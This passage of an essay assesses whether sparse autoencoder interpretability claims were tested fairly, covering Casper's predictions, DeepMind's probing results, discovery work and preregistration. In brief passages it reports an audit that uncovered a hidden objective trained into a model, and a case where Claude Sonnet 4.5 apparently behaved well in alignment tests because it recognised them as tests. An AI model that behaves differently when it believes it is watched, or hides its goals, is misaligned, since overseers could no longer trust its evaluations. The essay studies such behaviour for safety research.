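| Consequence | "We will withdraw the claim about control" | Nobody had relied on the claim |
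| Old result reported beside the new one | "AxBench score: 0.165" in the main results | It appears only in an appendix |

The signs depend on one another. Without a limit on attempts, a failing score means only that the team hasn't succeeded yet, and one of its designs will probably pass by luck eventually. Without a consequence, the team can report a failure honestly and carry on as before. The consequence need not be drastic, though it sometimes is, as when Google DeepMind's team gave SAE research lower priority. That decision was part of what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes as a pivot towards directly useful work. In a registered study, these commitments become a decision rule.

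Few replies to a bad score have all five signs. Jørgensen and Hansen, for example, deserve credit for reporting that their SAEs still scored below prompting, but a reader can't tell which result would have made them give up on SAEs for steering.

### Why a narrower claim needs a withdrawal

Narrowing a claim is often the right response to a failure, but a narrower claim is also easier to defend because it covers fewer cases. Lakatos discusses the conjecture that, for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A solid shaped like a picture frame is a counterexample because it has a hole. A defender can restrict the conjecture to solids without holes, and then exclude each new exception as it turns up, until the conjecture is true by definition because it covers only solids that satisfy the formula.

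The equivalent for SAEs would be the claim that they steer well on the concepts where they steer well. A rule for identifying the concepts in advance, such as Arad and colleagues' output score, prevents this circularity, but it doesn't settle what happens to the original claim. If the team keeps saying that SAEs let people control what a model writes, it can respond to any failure by defending only the narrow claim that SAEs steer well on the selected concepts, then repeat the broad claim in its next introduction or grant application. Successes on the selected concepts then seem to support the broad claim, while no result counts against it.

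Withdrawing the broad claim rules out that route. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) withdraws it in the title. Anyone who adopts that position has conceded the tasks on which SAEs lost. But the paper drew this distinction after the results were known, and says that it separates the existing negative results from the positive ones. Because the narrower claim was fitted to known results, real support for it has to come from new discovery tasks on which SAEs might fail.

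Some critics see any such narrowing of a claim as evasion. The satirical verse *Methodological disaster zone* accuses SAE researchers of it: "they scale back the claim, change the name". The accusation is fair only if the researchers still make the old claim elsewhere.

### Casper's ten predictions

Critics can also commit themselves in advance. On 5 May 2024 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher who had long argued that interpretability tools should prove useful to engineers, published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper. That paper, by Templeton and colleagues, came out later that month. The list is reproduced on the prediction market site Manifold, on a page titled *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. The last column gives Casper's own verdict on the paper.

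| | What the paper would do | Probability | Done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Have people judge whether the inputs that activate a latent seem coherent | 99% | Yes |
| 2 | Turn hand-picked latents up or down and observe the effect | 95% | Yes |
| 3 | Show a hand-picked example of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| 4 | Fine-tune a model through its SAE and beat baselines such as LoRA | 20% | No |
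| 5 | Show that running a model through its SAE removes abilities absent from the SAE's training data | 20% | No |
| 6 | Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No |
| 7 | Find and fix a new bug that wasn't in that data | 5% | No |
| 8 | Detect anomalies, such as jailbreaks, from the SAE's reconstruction error | 15% | No |
| 9 | Train a model to withstand disturbances to its latents | 10% | No |
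| 10 | Make arbitrary edits to a model, not just hand-picked ones | 5% | No |

Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, scored the paper by giving it 1 − *p* points for each thing it did that he had given probability *p*, and −*p* points for each thing it didn't do. Every item therefore costs the paper *p*, whether or not it happened, and every achievement adds 1. The total is the number of achievements minus the sum of the probabilities:

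3 − (0.99 + 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) = 3 − 3.74 = −0.74

Casper concluded that the paper "underperformed my expectations", and it did make only three achievements when he had expected 3.74 on average. But it achieved exactly the items he had thought more likely than not, which was the most probable combination given his own estimates. If the items were independent, the chance of three achievements or fewer was about 43%, so the score is not surprising. The score also depends on the critic's optimism. Someone who had given every item a 10% chance would have scored the same paper at 3 − 1 = +2.

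The list is more informative than the score. Casper said before the paper came out that the first three items wouldn't show that SAEs could compete with other techniques, so he couldn't have invented that distinction in response to the paper. The paper then delivered only those three.

One commenter replied that Casper undervalued the evidence about scale. Before the paper, people could reasonably have expected SAEs to work either better or worse on a large commercial model, and outside researchers couldn't run that experiment. None of the ten items on the list is about scale, so even complete success at scale would have added nothing to the score. This is a good objection to the list as a measure of the paper's scientific value, which Casper didn't deny (he called the experiments "brilliant"). It doesn't answer his claim about usefulness, which is separate from scientific value.

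Another commenter asked whether the paper's steering examples were already practical. Casper answered that the researchers hadn't started from a predetermined list of edits or compared SAEs with any other way of making them. AxBench later did both for steering, and SAEs scored far below LoRA. This is evidence against item 4, but it is indirect because AxBench didn't fine-tune models through their SAEs.

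Later work came closest to items 6 and 7. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, three of four teams found a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model, using SAEs among other techniques. That meets the "find" half of the items but not the "fix" half. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reported that agents with a new tool beat baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. The tool describes activations in ordinary sentences and isn't an SAE, so counting this result as a late success for SAEs would change the method being judged.

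### What would make a critic concede?

The Manifold market was on whether at least eight of the ten items would have happened by 26 May 2025, and it resolved to "no". This shows very little, because SAEs could hardly have passed the test. Three items had already happened, so a "yes" required five of the other seven. If those seven were independent and had the probabilities Casper gave for the single paper, the chance of that was about 1 in 1,600. Even if a year of work by everyone in the field had doubled each probability, the chance would have been under 2%. The market would also have resolved to "no" if SAEs had achieved four of the seven, even though that would have been a great success.

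Mayo's second condition requires the claim that SAEs don't work to be backed by a test that working SAEs would probably have passed. A low score on Spurious Correlation Removal doesn't meet this requirement, because even Chanin's perfect SAE scored lower than some imperfect ones on it.

Casper's own list does better. It has a date, probabilities and, for several items, a named competitor that SAEs would have to beat. But he doesn't say how many successes would have changed his mind. He also wrote in advance that success on items 4 and 5 wouldn't really be interpretability. That was honest, but it means that neither item could have counted against his view of interpretability.

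The commenter who raised the point about scale was no more precise. They said they would be more inclined to agree with Casper if Anthropic didn't make significant progress within a year on evaluating how robust its approach was, but they didn't say what would count as significant progress.

In October 2024 Casper published a second list of predictions, for the next big SAE paper from any of three companies, with probabilities that added up to 1.65. After a reader objected, he wrote in a comment that he would "commit to not complaining too much" if the paper did only one thing but did it really well. A deadline would have been better than "the next paper", because a team can publish the same work as one paper or five.

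He seems to have kept the promise. He welcomed a later result in a post titled "A New Proof of Concept for Useful Interpretability". When a commenter questioned how much it had achieved, he replied that he was assuming researchers could also steer with the latents they had identified, and that "identifying the problem is 80% of the challenge". This was generous, since he had insisted on both finding and fixing problems. He added that in practice he would expect developers to handle such a problem with more adversarial fine-tuning, so he hadn't conceded that SAEs beat the alternatives.

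## Judging the defence of sparse autoencoders after the 2025 negative results

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs performed worse than linear probes on a task where the team had expected them to do well. The result contributed to the team's decision to give SAE research lower priority. Several researchers replied that the task was a poor test of SAEs. Judging these replies by the three criteria requires knowing what the experiments measured.

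### The Google DeepMind experiment

The team reasoned that if SAEs could ever help with a task as hard as detecting deception, they should already make some easier task possible. It wanted a task that had an objective score, that other people cared about, and on which SAEs might have an advantage. It chose detecting harmful intent, which meant identifying prompts in which a user requests a chat model's help in doing harm, including those written to get round the model's safeguards.

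SAE probes were supposed to generalise better than dense probes. A dense probe uses all the activations, so it may learn incidental features of its training examples, such as their punctuation. A probe limited to a few SAE latents should be less likely to do this if the latents stand for concepts like danger or violence. The team trained its probes on 4,046 prompts, checked them on 1,014 similar ones, and tested them on 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts, which came from other sources and used other disguises. Some of the harmless prompts were designed to look harmful.

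The score was the AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Probe | Similar prompts | Out-of-distribution prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Dense linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE latent | Could not fit even the training prompts | Below the dense probe, though the best latent sometimes came close |
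| About 20 SAE latents | Near-perfect | Distinctly worse than the dense probe |
| Dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction | About 0.002 below the dense probe | 0.048 below the dense probe |

The team suspected that the original SAEs were at a disadvantage because they had not been trained on the model's side of conversations. Further training on chat data closed about half the gap. Under the first step, this counts as a new method tested with the old metric, and the team reported it that way.

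Because the dense probe scored 0.999, SAEs could at best have tied. Smith and colleagues say that coming close would have been a good sign, provided the SAE probe worked in a different way, but they give no number for "close". In their summary, they call the probes with about 20 latents distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts, but in their detailed results they say that five or more latents largely closed the gap. If they had written down a failing score beforehand, readers could tell which description matters.

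SAEs also contributed to the dense probe's better result. One latent seemed to respond to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this and similar giveaways from the data before the final comparison, so the dense probe could no longer learn them. The team thinks it could have found the giveaways without SAEs, given more time.

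After the SAEs lost, the authors became unsure whether even an ideal SAE should have won. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some. Latents may also represent accidents of the data just as well as they represent real concepts, in which case restricting a probe to a few latents would not favour the concepts. The authors guess that several of these explanations are true. These doubts deserve suspicion because they arose after the result, but they weaken the authors' own conclusion.

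### The 113 classification tasks

One task might suit SAEs badly, but in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had tested them on 113. These included deciding whether a headline ran on the front page and whether a name belongs to a basketball player. To imitate a practitioner choosing a method, the researchers trained five kinds of ordinary classifier for each task, picked the one that did best on validation data, and recorded its score on separate test data. Then they repeated the procedure with SAE probes among the options. If SAE probes are useful, the second score should be higher on average.

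With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAEs to help mainly in harder conditions, so they also tried as few as two training examples, very unequal classes, and training sets with up to half the labels wrong. On average, SAEs didn't help in any of these conditions. In a fourth condition, the test examples differed systematically from the training examples, and SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression. One latent scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French, where it wasn't active on the phrase at all.

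The choice of baseline made a large difference. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token of the text. When the baselines could use the whole text too, the share fell to 8.7%.

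The first authors describe several such reversals in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. For example, SAEs seemed to win on very noisy datasets until the authors stopped picking the best method by its test score. They write that they "really wanted SAEs to win", so hostility to SAEs is unlikely to explain the negative result.

A commenter on that post argued that even a perfect SAE might lose this comparison. The main experiments took activations from the same layer for every task, and the model may not represent the relevant concept there. Other tasks may depend on more concepts than the SAE probe can use. Baselines can avoid both problems by combining many weak clues. One respondent accepted that using a single layer somewhat favoured the baselines, but doubted that it made a big difference. The respondent also accepted that the results hardly matter to someone who only ever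 wanted SAEs for discovery.

### Marks, McGrath and Nanda

Tom McGrath, another interpretability researcher, responded to the DeepMind post by saying that unsupervised learning is "the only way to actually learn something new". He prefers the term "interpreter models" because he cares about the goal and not the details of the method. His reply counts as a different construct in the table from the first step, because he wants a tool that finds what nobody was looking for, and the experiment gave the tool a concept to look for.

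Neel Nanda, who co-authored both negative results, replied in the exchange that Marks copied under the post. He said people originally hoped that SAEs would find unknown things, represent them crisply and break activations down completely. He thinks the first hope is still promising but is a weaker claim by itself, and says his team tested the other two.

Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic, denied that sparse probing tests sparse autoencoders (SAEs). He expects that even with a perfect SAE, probes using a few latents might generalise no better than dense probes. In his view, the experiment tested the claim that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and he never found the arguments for that claim very strong.

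The disagreement depends on how likely an SAE with the right concepts was to beat the baseline. Suppose a reader thinks an SAE is equally likely to have the right concepts or the wrong ones, and that one with the wrong concepts would beat the baseline 10% of the time. If one with the right concepts would beat it 90% of the time, a loss cuts the reader's confidence that the SAE has the right concepts from 50% to 10%. If it would win just 30% of the time, that confidence falls only to 44%. The DeepMind team evidently began with something like the first estimate, and its later doubts brought it closer to the second.

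Some evidence counts against Marks. On the artificial data in Chanin's audit, sparse probing tracked fairly well how closely SAEs matched the known features. That suggests sparse probing can detect bad latents when the target is itself a feature, though harmful intent may not be one. Marks also objects only to probes limited to a few latents, but the probe on the SAE's reconstruction had no such limit and still lost 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts. The SAE had discarded information in the model's activations, which is direct evidence that its decomposition is incomplete.

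Marks suggests what he considers a fairer alternative, in which people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a probe may use. Kantamneni and colleagues had already tried a small version of this, with a language model instead of people. On three tasks where SAE probes generalised badly, the model ranked eight latents by relevance, and the researchers dropped the least relevant. This improved scores on two of the tasks by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the probes had lost on unfamiliar examples. This first result on the kind of test Marks prefers was not encouraging, though three tasks are too few to be conclusive.

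Nanda replied to Marks, mainly on practical grounds, that people want to detect harmful intent, so a large gap is "still a knock against SAEs" whether the fault lies with the SAE or with the concept. Both can be right, because Marks is talking about whether the latents are the right concepts and Nanda about whether they are useful.

Nanda added that he changed his mind because of several failures, including one at making a model forget dangerous knowledge, and other known flaws of SAEs. The failures are stronger evidence if they don't share a cause. If a failure is half as likely when SAEs are useful as when they aren't, three independent failures cut the odds that SAEs are useful to an eighth of their previous value, but the odds only halve if all three happened because one family of SAEs was poor. The two probing studies share two authors, and their main experiments used the same family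 of SAEs at the same layer of closely related models. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results with other SAEs on a Llama model, which makes a common fault less likely. AxBench found that SAEs also failed at steering, although Jørgensen and Hansen dispute how badly.

To show that his position was not new, Marks cited three records: a post describing an early version of one of his methods, a private message to Nanda, and a statement from April 2024. Each contains the claim that crude, partial understanding of a model could already be useful for safety. Nanda could have objected if Marks had misquoted the message. The records help date Marks's view of what interpretability is for, but none contains the claim that sparse probing would be a bad test.

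The method in that post became SHIFT, which Marks and his colleagues published in 2024. It is the strongest dated evidence for his alternative. In their experiment, a classifier guesses people's professions from their biographies but relies partly on gender. Someone reads descriptions of the latents the classifier uses and removes the latents about gender, without needing examples that separate gender from profession. Others later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well. Marks said this lowered his confidence that SHIFT would work on harder problems, but not his belief in the underlying idea.

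### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues give the best-developed defence in a position paper that appeared in 2025 and, in revised form, at ICML 2026. They argue that other methods beat SAEs on tasks where the researcher names the concept in advance, such as detecting happy tweets, but that SAEs succeeded where the task was to discover the concept, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline.

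The defence rests on reasons that don't depend on the scores. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so a classifier that uses the originals has an advantage. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, so prompting is a strong way to steer them. But neither logistic regression nor a prompt that names a concept can find concepts nobody has thought of. Errors also matter less in discovery, because once an SAE has suggested a concept, researchers can look for it in the texts without using the latent.

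The argument about lost information also applies to discovery, since an SAE can't reveal a concept it failed to learn. The division is also less clear than Peng and colleagues imply, because Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on a kind of discovery too. They used SAEs to look for unknown faults in datasets, and simple baselines found the same faults. Peng and colleagues discuss only that study's classification results.

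The dates partly support the defence. Its main positive example, *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, went online on 5 February 2025, before either probing study but about a week after AxBench and some months after two smaller negative results in 2024. Such a project takes more than a week to design, so the team almost certainly chose discovery as its goal without knowing about the large comparisons. (The team revised the paper on 18 March, so dating a particular metric requires checking the first version.) But the rule that SAEs are for unknown concepts came after the negative results.

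They don't name a result that would count against their position. They rightly say that individual hypotheses can fail, but an SAE could produce many failed hypotheses without contradicting the claim that SAEs are especially good at discovery. In their section on alternative views, they consider the objections that acting on known concepts matters more and that SAEs may turn out to be good at that too. They don't consider the possibility that a simple method beats SAEs at discovery, which is the obvious way for their position to be wrong.

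The 2026 version also concedes less. Its title no longer rules out acting on known concepts, and its text says that SAEs may have potential there, citing newer work such as Arad and colleagues' on steering. New evidence is a fair reason to soften a concession, but the change means that a failure on known concepts no longer counts against the position, while a success supports it.

### The replies under the three criteria

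The table covers Nanda's case against SAEs as well as the defences.

| Reply | Chosen before the results? | Independent argument? | Would failure count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks: sparse probing doesn't test whether the concepts are right | Partly. Records from 2024 show his aims and his preferred kind of test, but not his objection to sparse probing. | Mostly. The argument about a perfect SAE would discount a win as well as a loss, but it doesn't cover the reconstruction result. | Partly. He lost some confidence when a simple baseline did well on his own task, but set no failing score. |
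| McGrath: the point is to learn something new | Unclear. Discovery was an early hope for SAEs, but he cites no record and proposes no metric. | Partly. SAEs need no concept labels, whatever they score. That doesn't show they find more than other methods. | No. He names no test, and "interpreter models" could survive any failure of SAEs. |
| Nanda: the gap is still evidence against SAEs | Mostly, by his team's account. It chose the task and predicted an SAE advantage, but put no number on "close". | Yes for usefulness, since people want to detect harmful intent. Weak for whether the concepts are right, as his team's doubts show. | Mostly. He says a close second would have satisfied him, but he gives successes at discovery little weight. |
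| Peng and colleagues: SAEs are for unknown concepts | Partly. Work on discovery came before both probing studies, but the dividing rule came after. | Mostly. The reasons hold whatever the scores, though lost information should hurt discovery too. | No for the position as a whole. Only individual hypotheses can fail. |

Nanda had a low opinion of discovery, describing the few successes of SAEs as niche, contrived "or just in the domain of discovery". If discovery was one of the original hopes for SAEs, success there should count for something, even if it doesn't justify the field's level of investment. The DeepMind post, which predates the position paper, was more positive about discovery and listed generating hypotheses about labelled texts among the "signs of life" for SAEs.

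### How SAEs have done at discovery

The strongest result is still from *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, which Movva, Peng and colleagues published in February 2025. They start with texts that each have a known outcome, such as headlines with their click rates. They convert each text into an embedding and train an SAE on the embeddings. A regression then selects the latents that best predict the outcome, and a language model describes each one. These descriptions are the hypotheses, for example that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks.

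They also prove how much a poor description can cost. Let *S*(*Z*) be the difference in the average outcome between texts where a latent is active and texts where it isn't, and *S*(*Ẑ*) the same difference for texts that do or don't fit the description. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

|*S*(*Ẑ*) − *S*(*Z*)| ≤ (1 − min{recall, precision}) / min{Pr[*Ẑ* = 0], Pr[*Z* = 0]}

Precision is how often the latent is active when the text fits the description, and recall is how often the text fits when the latent is active. Suppose both are 0.9, and the latent and the concept each occur in 5% of headlines. The right-hand side is then 0.1 / 0.95, or about 0.105. If the latent is associated with a difference of 0.2 in the outcome, the described concept must be associated with a difference of at least 0.09. An imperfect latent can therefore still lead to a true hypothesis, although the same errors would directly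 hurt a classifier's performance.

On headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress, 45 of the SAE's 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of the three baselines. On datasets with known answers, the method beat the baselines by at least 0.06 in F1, a score that combines precision and recall. It was also more than ten times as fast as recent methods that rely on language models throughout, and cost less than a tenth as much. This is a solid win on a task where SAEs could have lost. One argument for the method was that language models could consider only a few examples at a time. They have improved a great deal since, so researchers should repeat the comparison with current models.

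The result supports SAEs as a tool for studying texts. It is much weaker evidence that they are useful for studying models, because the SAE was trained on embeddings of headlines and speeches. The hypotheses are also about readers and politicians, whereas a safety team wants to know what a model represents when it deceives someone.

Where researchers have looked for problems in datasets and models, the comparison with simple methods is less flattering.

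| What researchers looked for | With SAEs | With a simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| A giveaway in a dataset of human and AI text | A latent for punctuation revealed that AI texts more often ended in a full stop | Logistic regression also led to the giveaway |
| Wrong labels in a grammar dataset | A latent was active on ungrammatical sentences labelled as correct | Logistic regression flagged such sentences too |
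| A giveaway in the harmful-intent data | A latent revealed that only harmless prompts contained questions | The team didn't try one |
| A hidden objective in a model | SAEs helped auditors to find it | Searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline, according to Marks |

In the first two rows, the SAE revealed the fault first. Kantamneni and colleagues found the simple method only afterwards, and a method that can confirm a known fault might not have found it unaided. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that SAEs made the work considerably easier in practice, and that the simple method would probably miss a fault that was only the second or third strongest clue. It also suggests a benchmark in which people have to find such problems in a short time. If SAEs did worse than simpler methods on that benchmark, the result would count against Peng and colleagues' position.

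Later work uses SAEs for discovery more than it tests them. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used them to find differences between language models' answers. Grok-4 explicitly asked for more context more often than GPT-5, by 45.6 points, and GPT-OSS-120B produced garbled characters more often than a Qwen model, by 35.4 points. Few people would have thought to check for garbled characters. The project's first write-up, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, lists Smith and Nanda as supervisors. Both had co-written the post on the negative results, so they were still using SAEs for the purpose it had left open.

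*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies Movva and colleagues' approach to the signs of AI-written text, and reports that these signs make strong classifiers. But a classifier can do well by relying on a quirk of its dataset. In Kantamneni and colleagues' dataset, full stops separated AI text from human text quite well, with a score of 0.82, but only because of how the dataset was put together. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses part of this problem by letting researchers account for other variables when they select latents, though the researchers still have to think of those variables.

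*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) poses a more direct challenge. It proposes a language model agent with search tools that needs no training. In its test, each method must name the five main concepts in a model's average activations over a passage. A judge model then scores how important the concepts are and how much of the passage they cover, using either the passage itself or concepts that people wrote down. The SAEs are ordinary pre-trained ones, whereas Movva and colleagues trained theirs for each dataset. This setup is closer to how interpretability researchers use SAEs, and it could show that SAEs are worse than another method at discovery.

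The case that SAEs are better than other methods at discovery rests largely on Movva and colleagues' comparison, though some people already treat the matter as settled. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), a paper aimed partly at economists, says that most criticisms of SAEs still support their comparative advantage at discovery, and cites Peng and colleagues. The two probing studies do report that SAEs were useful for finding faults in data, but doing worse than other methods at detection isn't evidence that SAEs are good at discovery.

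### DeepMind's turn to proxy tasks

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the DeepMind team changed its standard of success. It gave up near-complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main goal. The team now picks a goal that matters for safety and measures progress with a proxy task, an objective test on current models. A proxy task is good if success on it would make the researchers believe they had made progress towards the goal.

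In the leading example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to have stopped misbehaving in Anthropic's alignment tests because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Nanda (2025) used this example in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for simple methods. The example is another task with a known concept, so Peng and colleagues could accept the result without withdrawing any of their claims.

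This changes the construct from understanding a network to being useful for safety, and the new metrics follow from that change. The team made the change after disappointing results, so it can't claim to have chosen its goal without knowing them. But both probing studies had already judged SAEs by practical tasks early in 2025, and the December post applies the same standard to new work.

The argument for the change doesn't depend on which method performs better. During 2024 the team had judged SAEs mostly by how well they reconstructed activations with few active latents, but it found that it couldn't tell what a given error meant for anything people wanted to do. That would be just as true if SAEs had excelled at probing. The argument also lowers the value of the team's own earlier work, which included new SAE designs with better reconstruction.

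The team's record on accepting failure is good so far. The post admits that the team predicted better generalisation from sparse SAE probes and was largely wrong. It also recommends setting a time limit on open-ended exploration (the team aims for two weeks) and moving on if no proxy task turns up. The weak point is its advice to adjust or replace a proxy task that stops tracking the goal. The advice is sensible, since a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions would pass a bad test and miss strategic deception. But a team that has just done badly on a proxy task can always suspect that the task had stopped tracking the goal. It needs evidence for this other than the bad result, and the post gives no rule for that.

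The team would also judge other people's reverse-engineering by its practical results, which is harder to justify. A commenter on the post objects that nobody can foresee how the most important breakthroughs will prove useful, citing Newton and Darwin. The team acknowledges in the post that ambitious work might succeed with more time. A few years without practical results is a reason for a safety team to work on something else, but it is weak evidence about whether reverse-engineering is possible.

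Potts, who helped to create AxBench, has accused SAE researchers in satirical verse of scaling back their claims and changing the name. The DeepMind team did scale back its claims, but it said so, explained which prediction had failed, and didn't use a new name to protect the old idea. In its March post, the team was also pessimistic about transcoders and crosscoders, the close relatives of SAEs that some researchers had moved on to, and in its December post it said that its new programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability. The charge comes closer to fitting McGrath's term "interpreter models", which is broad enough to stay in use after any particular method is abandoned, and Peng and colleagues' removal of the concession from their title.

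## How to preregister an interpretability study

A team that preregisters its study writes down its hypotheses, metrics and analysis in a time-stamped record before it sees any results, so readers can later tell which decisions came first. This settles in advance the kind of question that earlier papers left open. Peng and colleagues named no result that would count against their position on discovery, and Smith and colleagues gave no number for how close an SAE probe had to come to a dense one. The team can still change its plan later. Binney, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Practical routes to preregistration*, call the record "a plan not a prison" and recommend that authors report each change with a reason.

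For an interpretability study, the procedure has seven steps:

1. Explore freely on one model or layer, and leave other models, layers or data untouched.
2. Write down the claim and the construct behind it.
3. Fix the confirmatory test: the model, layers, data, metric, baselines and their tuning budget, random-network control, seeds and decision rule.
4. Name a fallback metric and the condition that triggers it.
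5. Time-stamp the record somewhere the team can't alter it.
6. Run the study.
7. Log every deviation, with its date and what the team knew at the time.

### Plain preregistrations and registered reports

In a plain preregistration, the team uploads its plan to a repository such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted without needing approval. Binney and colleagues point out that few if any journals ask reviewers to compare the finished paper with the plan. In a registered report, reviewers judge the introduction and methods before the study begins. If they accept the plan and the team follows it, the journal publishes the results however they turn out.

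A registered report lets reviewers fix a bad metric before the experiment is run, and it gives the team less reason to hide a failure. If Marks had reviewed a plan for DeepMind's probing experiment, his objection that sparse probing doesn't test SAEs would have been on record before anyone knew the score, and the team could have answered it or added the kind of test he prefers.

Registered reports are slower and less flexible, though. Binney and colleagues audited *Cortex*, the neuropsychology journal that introduced the format. Nearly half of the journal's ordinary articles studied people with a neuropsychological condition, but only one of its 62 registered reports did, probably because such people are hard to recruit on a fixed schedule. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer wrote in *Preregistering NLP research* (2021) that they knew of no natural language processing (NLP) journal that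 offered registered reports. A plain preregistration is probably the realistic choice for most interpretability studies. A registered report is worth the wait when a study is expensive or when researchers disagree about the metric.

### What exploration uses up

Exploration needs no plan, but a result that suggested a hypothesis can't also test it, so the team should divide its data before it starts looking. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied why language models sometimes write a single wrong plus or minus sign in an otherwise correct calculation. They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers, a "sign direction" in the activations and the thresholds for passing, and kept 2,253 new cases for the causal tests. On one task, subtracting the direction flipped 13 of 14 new minus-sign errors in Llama-3.3-70B. In Phi-4, where they could locate the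 sign just as well, it flipped almost nothing. Of their 29 preregistered checks, 23 passed, and they report the other six. Most of their figures pool the two batches, so a reader has to look for the numbers from the new cases alone.

Researchers can also hold back random seeds. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules a language model keeps during training, trained models with three extra seeds and set them aside unexamined for testing later predictions.

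Some choices have to wait until after training, so Hofman and colleagues split their preregistration form into two parts. Before training, researchers record the question, data, metrics and baselines. After training but before the final test, they record the finished model and any changes to their earlier answers. An SAE team could use the second part to say which SAE it picked and how.

One objection to preregistration is that interpretability experiments are cheap enough to run first and register afterwards. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested three language models on five benchmarks for under $5 of computing. In *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023), a dialogue between two invented philosophers, one philosopher argues that a researcher can look at the data, drop the hypothesis that failed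 and register the one that survived. Requiring registration before data collection would prevent this, but then each dataset could support only one registered study, and few NLP papers introduce new data.

When researchers already know some of the results before preregistering, the simplest remedy is to say which ones. Kurtulush registered the study on OSF on 9 May 2026 and stated that one model's accuracy on two of the benchmarks was already known. Readers can discount those two results and rely on the other thirteen. This depends on honesty, but dishonesty is clearer when a researcher makes a false statement than when they say nothing.

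A preregistered prediction is safer if it concerns a model that nobody outside its developer can run yet, because anyone can then check whether the record predates the model's release. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *From Plato to Aristotle*, a study of whether AI models represent things more similarly as they get larger. They fixed several sets of predictions before downloading the models concerned. But other people could already run those models, so readers have to rely on the team's own files to know that the predictions came first.

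The third remedy is to have outsiders prepare the test data and withhold the answers until the team has submitted its output. Organisers of machine learning competitions already do this.

### Fixing the test

A plan is precise enough when two strangers who follow it would reach the same verdict. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026), for example, predicted that the gap between two components of a model's activations would widen in larger models, but never defined the gap as a statistic and so had to leave the prediction ungraded.

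Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students in machine learning use their preregistration form to plan a prediction task. Several had to be reminded to commit to one way of preparing the data, and some forgot to say whether they would average a score over categories. One wanted to register two versions of the task, which would have been acceptable only with a rule for which version to report.

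The plan should also set a tuning budget for each baseline. Hofman and colleagues note that researchers may tune their own method more carefully than the baselines, which makes their method look better than it is.

The decision rule needs at least three outcomes, because a study can fail to settle the question. In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the geometry of SAE latents, each verdict depends on where the confidence interval falls relative to a threshold the researchers fixed in advance. If the interval straddles a threshold, the result is unresolved. *Natural Ungrokking* adds the outcome "unscoreable" for cases where the measuring instrument fails its own check, and never counts them as passes or failures.

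Before registering, the team should check that its rule can detect the predicted effect. Shi and colleagues predicted that a certain score would rise with the size of the test set for some pairs of models, and they found no such pair. But when they applied their rule to nine artificial examples built to show such a rise, it classified all nine as flat, so they rightly report the prediction as untested.

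Giving outcomes dramatic names is also risky. Another of Shi and colleagues' rules returned the verdict "genuine global loss" for a trend that had not been lost. They say the name was false as worded and explain what the numbers show. Describing the outcome in plain numerical terms would have avoided the problem.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues cite an argument by Szollosi and others (2020) that preregistration can make research more transparent but doesn't by itself improve reasoning or theory. For example, Shi and colleagues derived a theorem about one measure of similarity, then registered a prediction about a second measure that the theorem didn't cover. The prediction failed, but we can infer little about the theorem from that. A plan should therefore include the argument connecting the claim to the metric, so that readers can see what a failure would refute.

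### A specimen

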